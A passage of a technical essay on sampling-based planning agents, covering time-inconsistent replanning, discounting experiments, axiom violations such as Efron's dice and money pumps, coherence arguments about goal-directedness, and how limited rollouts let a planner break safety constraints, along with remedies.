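$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a positive number. The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it gets older, since this changes no comparison between policies, but it may not change their proportions.

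Geometric discounting, with $d_t^k=\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, meets this condition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor $\gamma$. Hyperbolic discounting does not meet it:

$$d_t^k=\frac{1}{1+\kappa(t-k)}$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the agent more short-sighted. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal. With $\kappa=1$ per day, the $110 is worth 3.4 and the $100 is worth 3.2 thirty days before the first payment. The two are equal nine days before it, and on the day itself the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55. A geometric discounter would prefer the same payment throughout.

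A fixed horizon can also cause time inconsistency, because it moves forward with the agent. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent that looks two steps ahead can claim a reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and a little more at each later one. The agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never claims the reward. An exhaustive planner with this horizon would do the same. The corridor agent does not have this problem, because its candidate plans always reach the end of the corridor. Lattimore and Hutter add that a long enough horizon does little harm, and that serious cases of time inconsistency seem rare in strategic games.

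The corridor agent therefore has time-consistent preferences but still behaves inconsistently. The definition of time-consistent preferences concerns the policies that are truly best, and an agent that cannot reliably find those policies may depart from its plan under any discounting.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows its preferences will change. It can treat its future selves as other players in a game, predict their actions and choose its present action accordingly. The corridor agent could do something similar. If it knew it finishes only 9% of the attempts it begins, it would stay at the start and collect, unless the prize was very large. Staying there would end the false starts, but the agent would never win the prize.

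### An erratic agent and a procrastinating one

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests how discounting affects a planning agent. The environment is much like the corridor. Six advances in a row earn 1,000, while collecting earns 4 and sends the agent back to the start. Aslanides had earlier built a similar chain of states for *AIXIjs* to test whether an agent could resist an immediate reward.

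The agent was AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows the true environment, so it had nothing to learn and could not be surprised. It planned with the tree search ρUCT, using 10,000 simulations per action, a ten-step horizon and an exploration constant of 0.01. Each run lasted 200 steps. The researchers varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1.0 and $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0.

To detect time inconsistency, researchers read the agent's plan off the search tree at every step by following the highest-valued actions. They then compared each action with what the previous step's plan had scheduled for that moment. If the two differed, they counted the action as inconsistent.

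With geometric discounting, the agent collected at every step when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or less and always went for the prize when $\gamma$ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it behaved "somewhat erratically" and occasionally switched between the two policies. Lamont and colleagues think the policies were worth nearly the same at that setting, so small errors in the tree search could change which one the agent chose.

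With hyperbolic discounting at $\kappa=1.8$, the agent planned at every step to collect once and then advance six times. Because it replanned each time, it kept collecting and never advanced. Lamont and colleagues describe the agent as procrastinating forever. The test counted 200 inconsistent actions, one for every step.

The procrastinating agent would look steady to an observer who saw only its actions, just like an agent that did not care about the prize. The test detected no inconsistent actions in any geometric run, including the erratic one.

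The test could miss erratic switching because it compares each action only with the most recent plan. Suppose an agent plans to advance six times. After the first step it changes the plan to two more advances followed by collecting, and does that. It has abandoned its original plan, but every action matches the plan made one step earlier, so the test detects no inconsistency. Lamont and colleagues acknowledge that an action may be inconsistent with older plans. They chose the narrower comparison to avoid false alarms, because the steps of a plan near the horizon are unreliable.

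The test would flag the corridor agent whenever it turned back, because its previous plan always called for another advance. The erratic agent must therefore have switched in some other way. A count of zero rules out sudden breaks with the latest plan, but it doesn't rule out gradual revision and is not evidence that the search was accurate. Changing preferences and search errors can both produce a break, so the cause can't be determined from a count above zero.

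A direct calculation casts doubt on the explanations for both results. At $\gamma=0.5$, going straight for the prize is worth about 31 in present terms, and collecting at every step about 8. At $\kappa=1.8$, setting out at once is worth 100, and collecting once first is worth about 89. Procrastination becomes the best choice only when $\kappa$ is above about 8. The search apparently undervalued setting out in both cases, possibly because such a small exploration constant lets it drop an action whose first few simulations miss the prize. There are only 1,024 sequences of ten actions, so simulating each once would have taken about a tenth of the budget and found the best one. The experiment illustrates what hyperbolic procrastination looks like, but doesn't establish that discounting alone caused the agent's behaviour.

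The paper also reports that the agent was short-sighted for $\kappa$ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above that. Its formula implies the reverse, which is what Lamont and colleagues report in the shorter conference version. The longer paper's statement is probably a mistake, so it isn't a sound basis for any conclusion.

### Ways to keep a plan

The simplest remedy is to include the rest of the previous plan among the new candidates. The corridor agent would then finish every attempt it began. If outcomes are random, the agent should simulate the old plan again instead of reusing its old estimate. The optimizer's curse has probably inflated that estimate, so reusing it would make the agent keep the plan for too long.

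A planner that reuses part of its search tree, as ρUCT can, preserves more than one plan. In a deterministic environment, most of the simulations may carry over, but only while the model stays the same. *Adaptive Sampling using POMDPs with Domain-Specific Considerations* (Salhotra, Denniston and colleagues, 2021) is about robots that decide where to take measurements, for example of algae in a lake. Each measurement changes the robot's model of the water, so the planner has to throw away the old tree and start again.

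The agent can also carry out several actions before it plans again. If the corridor agent performs two actions of each winning plan before replanning, it finishes 45% of its attempts. It finishes 74% with three actions and 94% with four, which is the number the simulated driving agent uses. Robots that learn to predict short sequences of actions instead of single ones benefit in a similar way. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that longer sequences can make movement smoother, while replanning after every small motion takes a lot of computation and can make a robot hesitate. However, a robot in the middle of a long sequence is slow to react when it touches something unexpectedly or when its beliefs turn out to be wrong.

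Salhotra and colleagues let the planner decide how far to follow each plan. After each search, it compares the two best actions with a t-test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if the actions were equally good. If this probability is below 5%, the robot takes the best action, moves down the tree and tests the next pair. Otherwise it plans again. The test fails if the actions are too similar or the planner has simulated them too few times. Simulations soon become too few because their number falls exponentially with depth. In simulated experiments with five random seeds, the robot earned about the same reward as one that replanned after every action, with far fewer rollouts. With a stricter method, the robot almost never took a second action before replanning, because the method needed more rollouts than the planner had.

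A related rule makes the agent replan at every step but switch only if the new plan looks better by some margin. Suppose the agent gives the old plan and one new plan ten fresh rollouts each, with a standard deviation of 1:

| Margin required | Switches per step if both plans are equally good | Average number of steps to switch if the new plan is better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2 |
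| 1 | 1.3% | 7.6 |

With a margin of 1, the agent rarely switches without a reason, but when circumstances change in favour of the new plan, it continues with the old one for several steps. In general, a larger margin reduces needless switches but delays useful ones. Extra rollouts reduce both mistakes only if the margin is above zero and smaller than the real improvement. If the new plan is better by 0.5, a margin of 0.25 meets this condition, but with a margin of 1, extra rollouts would make the agent even slower to switch.

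Removing some of the randomness can also make a planner more consistent. If the corridor agent used the same ten random sequences at every step, it would never turn back, because the first five actions of a winning sequence of six also win from the next position. However, only about 15% of such agents would win the prize, and they would do so every time. The rest would never set out, because they would have no winning sequence in their list and the list would never change. In most environments, the planner would also have to shift the sequences forward by one step each time. Robot controllers can instead draw candidates whose forces change gradually. This makes the motion smoother, but the planner will rarely simulate an emergency stop.

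### How often to plan again

Recent experiments with language models have given conflicting results on how often an agent should replan. These agents write their plans in words instead of comparing rollouts, but each new plan still depends partly on chance. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter language model play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and explore a graph in which it could see only its surroundings. Across 100 runs of each task, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the graph, it retraced its steps most often when it planned before every action.

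Paglieri and colleagues attribute this partly to instability, which they describe with the formula

$$C_{\text{noise}}=k\,f\,(1-\bar Q)$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar Q$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does most harm when the plans are poor. They did not measure this cost directly, and they suggest that excessive reasoning and longer inputs may also have made the agent worse.

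They then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. It scored slightly higher in Crafter than the untrained large model (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% less text. According to another language model that judged the plans, the last stage of training raised the share of plans it completed from 16% to 20%, and the share it dropped for good reason from 35% to 41%.

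*PilotRL* (2025) reports that frequent planning had the opposite effect. Its agent, also with 8 billion parameters, followed instructions in the simple grid worlds of BabyAI. Its success rate fell by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. Its routes were shortest when it planned at every step, and averaged 18.2 steps when it planned every two steps and 24.5 when it planned every five. The paper attributes this to frequent updates letting the agent correct errors before they add up. However, the agent had been trained to plan at every step, which may have put the slower schedules at a disadvantage. The two results are compatible if this agent's plans were good enough for replanning to correct more errors than it introduced.

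Instead of replanning on a fixed schedule, an agent can wait until something surprises it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner does something it didn't expect. In one setting, it replanned 2.0 times per episode and earned 1,533 points. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, and two other rules led to 119 and 169 replans with similar rewards. The corridor agent would never turn back if it replanned only when surprised, because nothing in the corridor can surprise it. However, this approach depends on the agent noticing when its expectations were wrong.

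When a surprise does invalidate part of a plan, the agent can repair that part or start again. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for this choice. Let $d$ be the share of the plan that the damage affects, $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$ the costs of computing a repair and a new plan, and $\Delta(d)$ the value lost because the repaired plan is worse than the best new one. A repair changes a fraction $\delta_R(d)$ of the plan's $n$ actions and replanning a fraction $\delta_P$. Each change costs $\sigma$, because other people or agents may be relying on the plan. Repair is better as long as

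$$c_P-c_R(d)+\sigma n\,[\delta_P-\delta_R(d)]>\Delta(d)$$

The agent should therefore repair minor damage and replan after major damage, or give up if neither is worthwhile. Replanning can change much more of the plan than repair does. Tewari cites an experiment by Fox and colleagues in which repair changed 8.9% of a plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

Tewari concludes that if replanning uses no resources, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. This follows from his main model's assumption that replanning always finds the best plan available, although an extension allows it to fail. A sampling planner has another reason to keep a plan, since its next search may not find one as good. After its first advance, the corridor agent has an undamaged plan that nobody else relies on. It should keep that plan even if replanning uses no resources, because ten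 new candidates have only a 27% chance of including the winning sequence.

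## When sampling breaks the axioms of rational choice

The corridor agent contradicts plans it made one step earlier. A sampling planner's choices can also contradict each other when no plan is involved, for example when it takes option A over B, B over C and C over A. Decision theorists have proposed conditions, called axioms, that the choices of a rational agent should meet. A sampling planner can break three of them:

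- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Dominance: an agent never chooses an option if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some.
- Regularity: adding an option never makes an agent more likely to choose one of the others.

An exhaustive planner with a correct model meets all three axioms. It calculates the exact expected value of each option and picks the highest. Its preferences follow the order of these values, so they cannot form a cycle. An option that dominates another has a higher value, and adding a new option doesn't change the values of the others. A sampling planner may have exactly the same goal, but it compares estimates that it makes from new samples for each choice.

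### Transitivity and Efron's dice

The statistician Bradley Efron devised four dice that make the violation of transitivity easy to calculate. Suppose the agent chooses one of two dice to roll and scores the number it rolls. To choose, it simulates one roll of each die and picks the die with the higher simulated roll.

| Die | Faces | Average | Beats the next die, one rollout each | Beats the next die, two rollouts each |
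|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | 67% | 44% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 67% | 44% |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | 67% | 56% |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 67% | 56% |

With one rollout per die, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each two times out of three. Its goal is to score as many points as possible, which would put C first and A last. It usually prefers B to C because C's average is higher only because two of its faces are sixes, and a single rollout misses them two thirds of the time.

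With two rollouts of each die, C beats B five times in nine, because it needs only one six in two rolls to win. A no longer beats B more than half the time. The cycle disappears, and the agent's majority choices agree with the true averages. C's advantage over B grows unevenly, because the possible averages change with the number of rolls. If a coin flip settles ties, C wins 70% of the time with three rollouts, 60% with four and about 96% with a hundred.

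Rewards that follow a bell curve cannot produce a stable cycle like this, because under the misranking formula given earlier, the better of two options always wins more than half of the comparisons. The dice form a cycle because their results are lopsided, as rewards often are when an option's value comes from rare events.

If the agent simulates one roll of each of the four dice and picks the die with the highest roll, it chooses A 22% of the time, B 11%, and C and D 33% each. It earns 3.04 points on average, barely more than the 3.00 it would earn by picking a die at random.

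### Regularity and the useless option

Suppose a planner divides 100 rollouts equally between two options whose true values differ by $D=0.2$, and each rollout has standard deviation $s=1$. With 50 rollouts each, it chooses the worse option 16% of the time. If we add a third option so bad that the planner never chooses it, the planner still has to simulate it to find that out. If a third of the rollouts go to this option, the other two get 33 each, and the chance of choosing the worse of them rises to 21%. Adding eight such options instead of one would raise it to 33%.

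The violation comes from the shared budget. If each option had its own fixed number of rollouts, regularity would hold, because an option with the highest average in a large set also has the highest average in any smaller set that includes it. Adding competitors could therefore not raise its chance of being chosen.

A planner can limit the damage by dropping bad options early, as Gumbel MuZero does. If it gives the three options ten rollouts each, discards the hopeless one and divides the remaining 70 rollouts between the other two, it chooses the worse of those two 17% of the time.

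Coverage errors also break regularity. Suppose the corridor agent has a third action, standing still, which earns nothing and which it has no reason to take. There are now $3^6=729$ sequences of six actions instead of 64, and still only one wins the prize. With ten candidates, the extra action raises the chance that the agent takes the small reward at the start from 85% to 99%.

### Dominance and shared luck

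Suppose a coin toss determines what two options pay. Option A pays 11 on heads and 1 on tails, while option B pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A pays 1 more than B however the coin lands, so it dominates B. But a planner that simulates one separate toss for each option will prefer B a quarter of the time, when the toss for B lands heads and the toss for A lands tails.

More rollouts at first make the planner more likely to prefer B. It prefers B 33% of the time with ten independent rollouts per option, and 8% of the time with a hundred. With a single toss each, the two coins agree half the time, and A then wins by its one point. Over ten tosses each, the two options seldom get the same number of heads, so A wins this way less often.

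With common random numbers, the planner tests both options against the same tosses $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$. The difference between their averages is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[A(\omega_i)-B(\omega_i)\big]$$

If A dominates B, no term in this sum is negative, so even a single shared rollout cannot reverse the ranking. Shared rollouts can still produce a tie if A is better only in rare circumstances that they miss.

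This protection depends on which events the planner pairs. Suppose option A′ pays 1 on heads and 11 on tails, with B unchanged. A′ is still at least as likely as B to reach any given level of reward, which is called stochastic dominance. But B pays more on heads, so a planner with one shared rollout chooses B half the time, compared with a quarter for independent rollouts. Sharing rollouts doesn't prevent coverage errors either.

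### Players who try each action once

Economists studied choices of this kind in games before the recent work on planning. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) describes a driver new to a town who tries each route to work once and then always takes the one that was fastest. She may reject the best route because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. The players in the paper choose their actions in a game the same way, either by trying each one or by imagining what would follow.

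A player needs to know only which actions she can take. She tries each one once, against an opponent drawn at random from the population, and adopts the action with the best result. The population is in equilibrium when the share of players who play each action equals the chance that a newcomer would adopt it.

Suppose action $a$ pays 2 against $a$ and 4 against $b$, while action $b$ pays 3 against $a$ and 1 against $b$. If a share $p$ of the population plays $a$, a newcomer who tries each action once prefers $b$ only when she meets $a$ both times, which has probability $p^2$. In equilibrium $p=1-p^2$, so about 62% of people play $a$. In the Nash equilibrium, where everyone responds optimally to the true shares, 75% would.

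With three or more actions, people may keep choosing dominated ones. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people have two books each. Each values each of her own books at 1 and each of the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give away without any promise of a return. Keeping both books is best whatever the other person does. In one equilibrium nobody gives anything, but in another people give no books 52% of the time, one book 28% and two books 20%. A player who happened to receive two books when she tried giving some away, and none when she tried keeping both, concludes that giving is better.

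This mistake benefits everyone. The average player ends up with books worth about 3.4, compared with 2 if nobody gives. In another game, Osborne and Rubinstein show that players can become worse off as they test their actions more thoroughly. The average payoff is about 0.66 with one trial per action, but it falls towards zero as the number of trials grows.

If there are only two actions, a strictly dominated action, one that does worse whatever the opponent does, is never played in equilibrium. If a positive share $q$ of the population plays it, a newcomer adopts it with probability at most $q(1-q)$, which is less than $q$, so that share cannot be an equilibrium. The coin example above does not contradict this, because a coin's behaviour does not depend on what players choose.

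Players who sample may choose a dominated action, but Osborne and Rubinstein prove that they are never more likely to choose it than the action that dominates it. For any set of trials in which the dominated action wins, swapping the opponents that the two actions met gives an equally probable set in which the dominating action does at least as well as the winner did. A higher average alone does not guarantee this. Among Efron's dice, C has a higher average than B but loses to it two times in three.

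The players make these errors because they test every action separately. Osborne and Rubinstein contrast them with a player who imagines one action by her opponent and compares all her own actions against it. She would never choose a strictly dominated action, but she would have to understand that the same action by her opponent affects all her options. A program that uses common random numbers relies on the same kind of knowledge about its simulator.

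Osborne and Rubinstein also study players who try each action $k$ times and compare the totals. Any limit of these players' equilibria as $k$ grows is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not such limits.

Adding identical copies of an action can also draw choices away from an alternative. In one example with a single alternative, its equilibrium share is 50% against one copy, 38% against two and 16% against ten. Each copy gets its own trial, so adding copies makes it more likely that at least one trial goes well. An agent that recognised the copies as the same action could pool their trials and avoid this effect.

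### Later work on sampling equilibrium

In a later model, also by Osborne and Rubinstein, players observe the actions of a few other people and respond optimally to that sample. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) calls this action sampling and the earlier procedure payoff sampling. An action sampler evaluates all her options against the same sample of actions, so sampling error alone never leads her to choose a strictly dominated action.

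Experiments lend some support to both models. According to *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games*, the models predicted people's choices better than Nash equilibrium, and better than quantal-response equilibrium, in which players know the true average payoffs but respond with some randomness. The paper also discusses experiments in which participants saw the exact current payoff of each action. They had little reason to sample, so the results are less informative about choices under uncertainty.

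Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, combines the two sources of randomness. Each agent observes $k$ others, estimates the payoffs from this sample and then chooses by the Boltzmann model, here called the logit rule. For large $k$, the probability of choosing action $i$ is approximately

$$P_i\,(1+\hat v_i+\hat q_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability with full information. The term $\hat v_i$ is a "variance premium", which favours actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of their competitors. The term $\hat q_i$ is a correction for payoffs that do not change in a straight line with the population's behaviour. Both shrink in proportion to $1/k$.

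Sampling therefore makes choices more random and also shifts them toward variable options. Suppose three options always pay 0, and a fourth pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. All four have the same expected value, but a planner that runs one rollout of each picks the fourth whenever its rollout returns 1, which is half the time. An observer might conclude that the agent prefers risk, although its goal includes no such preference.

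### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people can exploit an agent that violates it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean repeatedly offers to swap her contract for one she prefers, for $20 each time. After three swaps, the academic has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over. The book claims that similar arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

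A trader can use Efron's dice to turn the sampling planner into a money pump by repeatedly offering it, for a fee, the die that usually beats the one it holds. The new die wins in the agent's simulation two times in three, always by at least one point, so the agent then accepts any fee below one point. After about six offers, it has traded through all four dice and holds its original die again. If each fee is just under one point, the agent has lost almost four points by then, which is more than the best die's average roll.

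The trader can exploit the agent even without a preference cycle, because random choice sometimes leads the agent to pay to swap a good option for a bad one and later pay to swap back. With two rollouts of each die, the agent's majority preferences are transitive, but it still accepts about half of the same offers, and a full round takes about eight offers instead of six. An exhaustive planner that held B would pay up to a third of a point for C and then refuse every further trade.

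Suppose an agent again faces two options with $D=0.2$ and $s=1$, and runs ten new rollouts of each before it answers an offer. A trader earns the most, about 0.06 per offer, by charging a fee of about 0.3. The agent also loses by sometimes holding the worse option. Without a trader, it loses only from ordinary misranking, by 0.065 per decision on average. Exploitation is therefore a threat mainly when someone can predict the agent's choices, repeat the offer many times and collect the fee.

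Philosophers disagree about what a money pump proves, even for an agent whose preferences really are cyclic. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that critics have challenged both the claim that such an agent is open to exploitation and the claim that this makes it irrational. The classic argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity, such as those involving indifference.

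A common reply is that the agent could see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers with a modified series of deals that relies on dominance reasoning. Other pumps work against agents that reason backwards from the last trade. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider this backward reasoning implausible because of what it assumes about the agent's rationality, and propose a pump they find simpler and more convincing. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, which adopts a plan and keeps to it, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness.

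Looking ahead would only partly help a sampling planner. If its rollouts covered the whole series of trades, they would show that a full round leaves it with the same die and fewer points. But it might still plan to stop at a die that happened to roll well in those rollouts, give up points for the swap, and then change its plan after the next search. Sticking to its plan would protect it, as it protects the corridor agent.

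The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the formal arguments rule out this kind of protection by assuming the agent cannot remember earlier choices. That is a strong assumption about people, but it accurately describes a planner that discards its rollouts after every action. Such a planner would become much harder to exploit if it kept its old rollouts and added new ones, because its estimates would settle and it would stop swapping.

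### When consistency costs more than it saves

An agent can make its choices more consistent by running more rollouts, but this takes time and computation. For the two options with $D=0.2$, raising the number of rollouts from ten to a hundred per option reduces the average loss from 0.065 to 0.016. This improvement of about 0.05 requires 180 extra rollouts, so it is worthwhile only if the time and computation for each rollout reduce the agent's payoff by less than about 0.0003. Otherwise the agent does better with ten rollouts per option, even though its choices are less consistent.

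In the lecture notes *Bounded Rationality*, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which action an agent should choose, but does not require the agent to compute anything. If an agent can turn left, turn right or first calculate which is better, calculating generally has a lower expected utility than one of the turns because it takes effort. For example, a person running to catch a ball can do well by keeping the angle to the ball within a certain range, without working out its path.

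That leaves the question of how an agent finds the best action without calculating. In an example from the notes, someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows logically from facts that most people know. Hardly anyone is certain of it, though probability theory requires them to be.

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, raised the same difficulty in 1967. His example, discussed in Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), is a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that it could not, because deciding how much to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend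 on that decision.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that this regress is harmless in practice. He pointed to scientists who estimate a quantity by random simulation because calculating it exactly would take too long. They might spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing a method and then hours of computer time running it. Hacking thought they could ignore the time spent on the last and highest decision, just as they round off other small amounts.

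Icard agrees with Hacking about the scientists but objects that the cost of deciding how to think may not always be small. He treats a simulation as a way of buying information, which is worth running if it is expected to improve the decision by more than it costs. To test the idea, he had simulated agents make decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100, where drawing a sample cost about 1.5 on average. Over 100,000 runs, they earned the following:

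| Samples per decision | Average utility after costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 67.4 |
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 9 | 61.1 |
| Adjusted to the cost of a sample | 68.5 |

As in *One and Done?*, a few samples were enough. The last agent used a simple rule to set the number of samples, from one when each sample took a lot of effort to 15 when it took little. Using the rule took as much effort as one extra sample. Such a rule stops the regress because the agent follows it without evaluating whether it is worth following. However, the designer chose the rule in advance, and a rule that suits one environment may waste effort in another.

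Icard concludes that an agent cannot consult decision theory in every situation, because consulting it is a form of deliberation and, by the theory's own standards, it is sometimes better to act without deliberating. The theory can still help a designer choose a rule or an observer assess one.

Limited computation justifies only the inconsistencies that would take a lot of computation to remove. Some take little to remove. Common random numbers require no extra rollouts, and remembering the last plan uses little memory. The right amount of computation also depends on how often a mistake can recur. A planner that will receive a thousand offers from a trader has more reason to settle its ranking than one that faces a single choice.

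Consistency is not valuable in itself. An agent that always ranks Efron's dice in the order A, B, C, D has transitive preferences, so no trader can lead it through a cycle of trades. But it averages 2.67 points per choice among the four dice, while the inconsistent agent with one rollout per die averages 3.04.

### Coherence without goals, and goals without coherence

Some writers on AI draw a further conclusion from money pumps. If a highly capable agent would remove every inconsistency that others could exploit, it should look like a maximiser of expected utility, and one might infer that it pursues a goal. Rohin Shah rejects the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action, and define

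$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the agent's policy takes }a\text{ after }h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway, and no other policy does better. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Both maximise expected utility in this sense, but neither seems to have a goal, so it is unclear in what sense anyone could exploit them.

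The construction works for sampling planners too. With a fixed random seed, the agent in the dice example follows a definite policy, and we can write a utility function that rewards each swap it makes. If its choices are truly random, they maximise a utility function that values all histories equally. The agent counts as incoherent only if its utility must depend solely on the points it ends up with. Whether behaviour violates the axioms therefore depends on what counts as an outcome, and Shah acknowledges that the axioms have more content when outcomes are states of the world instead of entire histories.

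One objection to Shah is that such a utility function explains nothing, because it just lists the agent's actions. A simple function that predicts behaviour in new situations would be much better evidence of a goal. Shah partly agrees, and expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because people can only write down fairly simple functions. He also agrees that nobody would build a twitching superintelligence. He claims only that intelligence and coherence do not establish a goal without further facts about how the agent came about.

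Sampling planners show that the inference also fails in the other direction, because an agent can make incoherent choices and still have a goal. The agent that cycles through Efron's dice, for example, has an explicit goal and uses all its simulations to pursue it.

Shah also mentions the argument that people should not expect to notice incoherence in an agent much more intelligent than they are, because the agent could notice it too. The agent might leave some failures that are not worth fixing, but the argument implies that people could not find any they could exploit. This assumes that the agent examines its own choices at least as thoroughly as the observer does. A planner that runs only ten rollouts for a decision may make a mistake that an observer with a million rollouts can easily find, even if the planner could reason well with more time.

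### Random choice and inconsistent preference

A person with truly cyclic preferences and a planner with too few rollouts may make the same sequence of choices for different reasons. The person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A even after unlimited reflection. The planner has a consistent ranking, given by the true expected values, but can only estimate it from its rollouts. Like this planner, the players that Osborne and Rubinstein describe have ordinary preferences and optimise given their beliefs. They are imperfect only in how they connect actions with consequences.

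The difference affects whether exploitation counts as a failure by the agent's own standards. Someone with cyclic preferences can argue that each swap was an improvement worth the fee, so it is unclear why the final loss of money should outweigh three gains. That argument fails for the planner, because its objective assigns each option a single value, and by that measure the swaps produced no net gain to offset the fees.

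A single cycle of choices is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. If three options are equally good and the agent compares each pair with new rollouts, its three choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the options are worth 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with $s=1$. The choices then form a cycle 17% of the time with ten rollouts per option in each comparison, and less than 1% of the time with a hundred. An agent with fixed cyclic preferences would produce the cycle every time, however many rollouts it ran.

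Repeating the choices does not always show whether sampling caused a cycle, because Efron's dice produce a stable cycle even when the agent's goal is consistent. Anyone who can change the planner's settings can test this better by increasing the number of rollouts. If the cycle disappears, as it does for the dice, sampling caused it. If it remains when the estimates are nearly exact, the cause is the agent's objective or the way it compares options.

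## When sampling breaks safety rules

An agent can also break a safety rule set by its designers, such as never entering a certain zone or keeping the chance of a collision below 1%. An exhaustive planner with a correct model computes the exact risk of every plan, so it never picks one that breaks the rule if it has an alternative. A sampling planner detects only the violations that happen in its rollouts, so it can check every candidate plan against the rule and still pick one that breaks it.

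### Failures that no rollout shows

If a plan breaks the rule with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. This is the coverage formula applied to chance events instead of candidates. When $p$ is 1%, a set of 50 rollouts contains no violation about 60% of the time. The planner needs 299 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 30,000 if $p$ is 1 in 10,000.

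When none of the rollouts includes a possible failure, the planner estimates its risk as zero. A dangerous plan then looks as safe as a harmless one, however serious the failure would be.

### Choosing among plans that look safe

Choosing among many plans makes this worse. Suppose ten attractive plans each fail 5% of the time, and the planner tests each with 20 rollouts. Each plan has a 36% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99%. If these plans are shortcuts worth 10 and the only safe plan is worth 8, a planner that picks the best plan without a simulated failure will nearly always take a shortcut, and carrying it out will cause an accident about 5% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, the chance of at least one accident is 64%.

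This is the optimizer's curse applied to risk, and more rollouts reduce it. To accept a shortcut no more than 5% of the time, the planner needs 59 rollouts if there is one shortcut, 103 rollouts of each if there are ten, and 148 of each if there are a hundred. A larger simulation budget prevents accidents only if enough of it goes into testing each plan. If the planner uses it all to consider new candidates, the chance that a dangerous plan passes by luck increases.

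Replanning can have the same effect with a single shortcut. If an agent waits at the entrance and tests the shortcut with 20 new rollouts at every step, the shortcut has a 99% chance of passing at least once within ten steps. However, an agent already on the shortcut also keeps testing it, and may notice the danger while it can still turn back.

Common random numbers help if the plans fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten shortcuts fail whenever the floor is wet, which happens 5% of the time. If the planner tests them against the same 20 simulated floors, they all pass or all fail, and the chance that any pass is 36%, compared with 99% if each shortcut is tested on its own 20 floors.

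The planner can also choose its candidates first and then check them with rollouts that played no part in the choice. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses this separation for optimisation problems with random constraints. If $N$ candidates share a separate sample of $M$ simulated cases, each candidate's observed success rate should exceed the required rate by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2M}}$$

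With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that clears this higher bar meets the requirement. For 1,000 candidates, a million cases and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.22 percentage points. For ten candidates and 1,000 cases, it is 5.1 points, which is too much for a rule that allows a 1% risk. However, the formula is more cautious than necessary when failures are rare. If the planner accepts only those of the ten candidates with no failures in 1,000 fresh rollouts, we can be 95% confident that the one it picks fails less than 0.53% of the time.

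### Penalties, filters and chance constraints

Designers can build a rule into a sampling planner in three main ways. For a candidate $c$, let $\hat V(c)$ be the average reward across its rollouts and $\hat p(c)$ the share of those rollouts that break the rule.

- A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each violation, so the planner maximises $\hat V(c)-\lambda\,\hat p(c)$.
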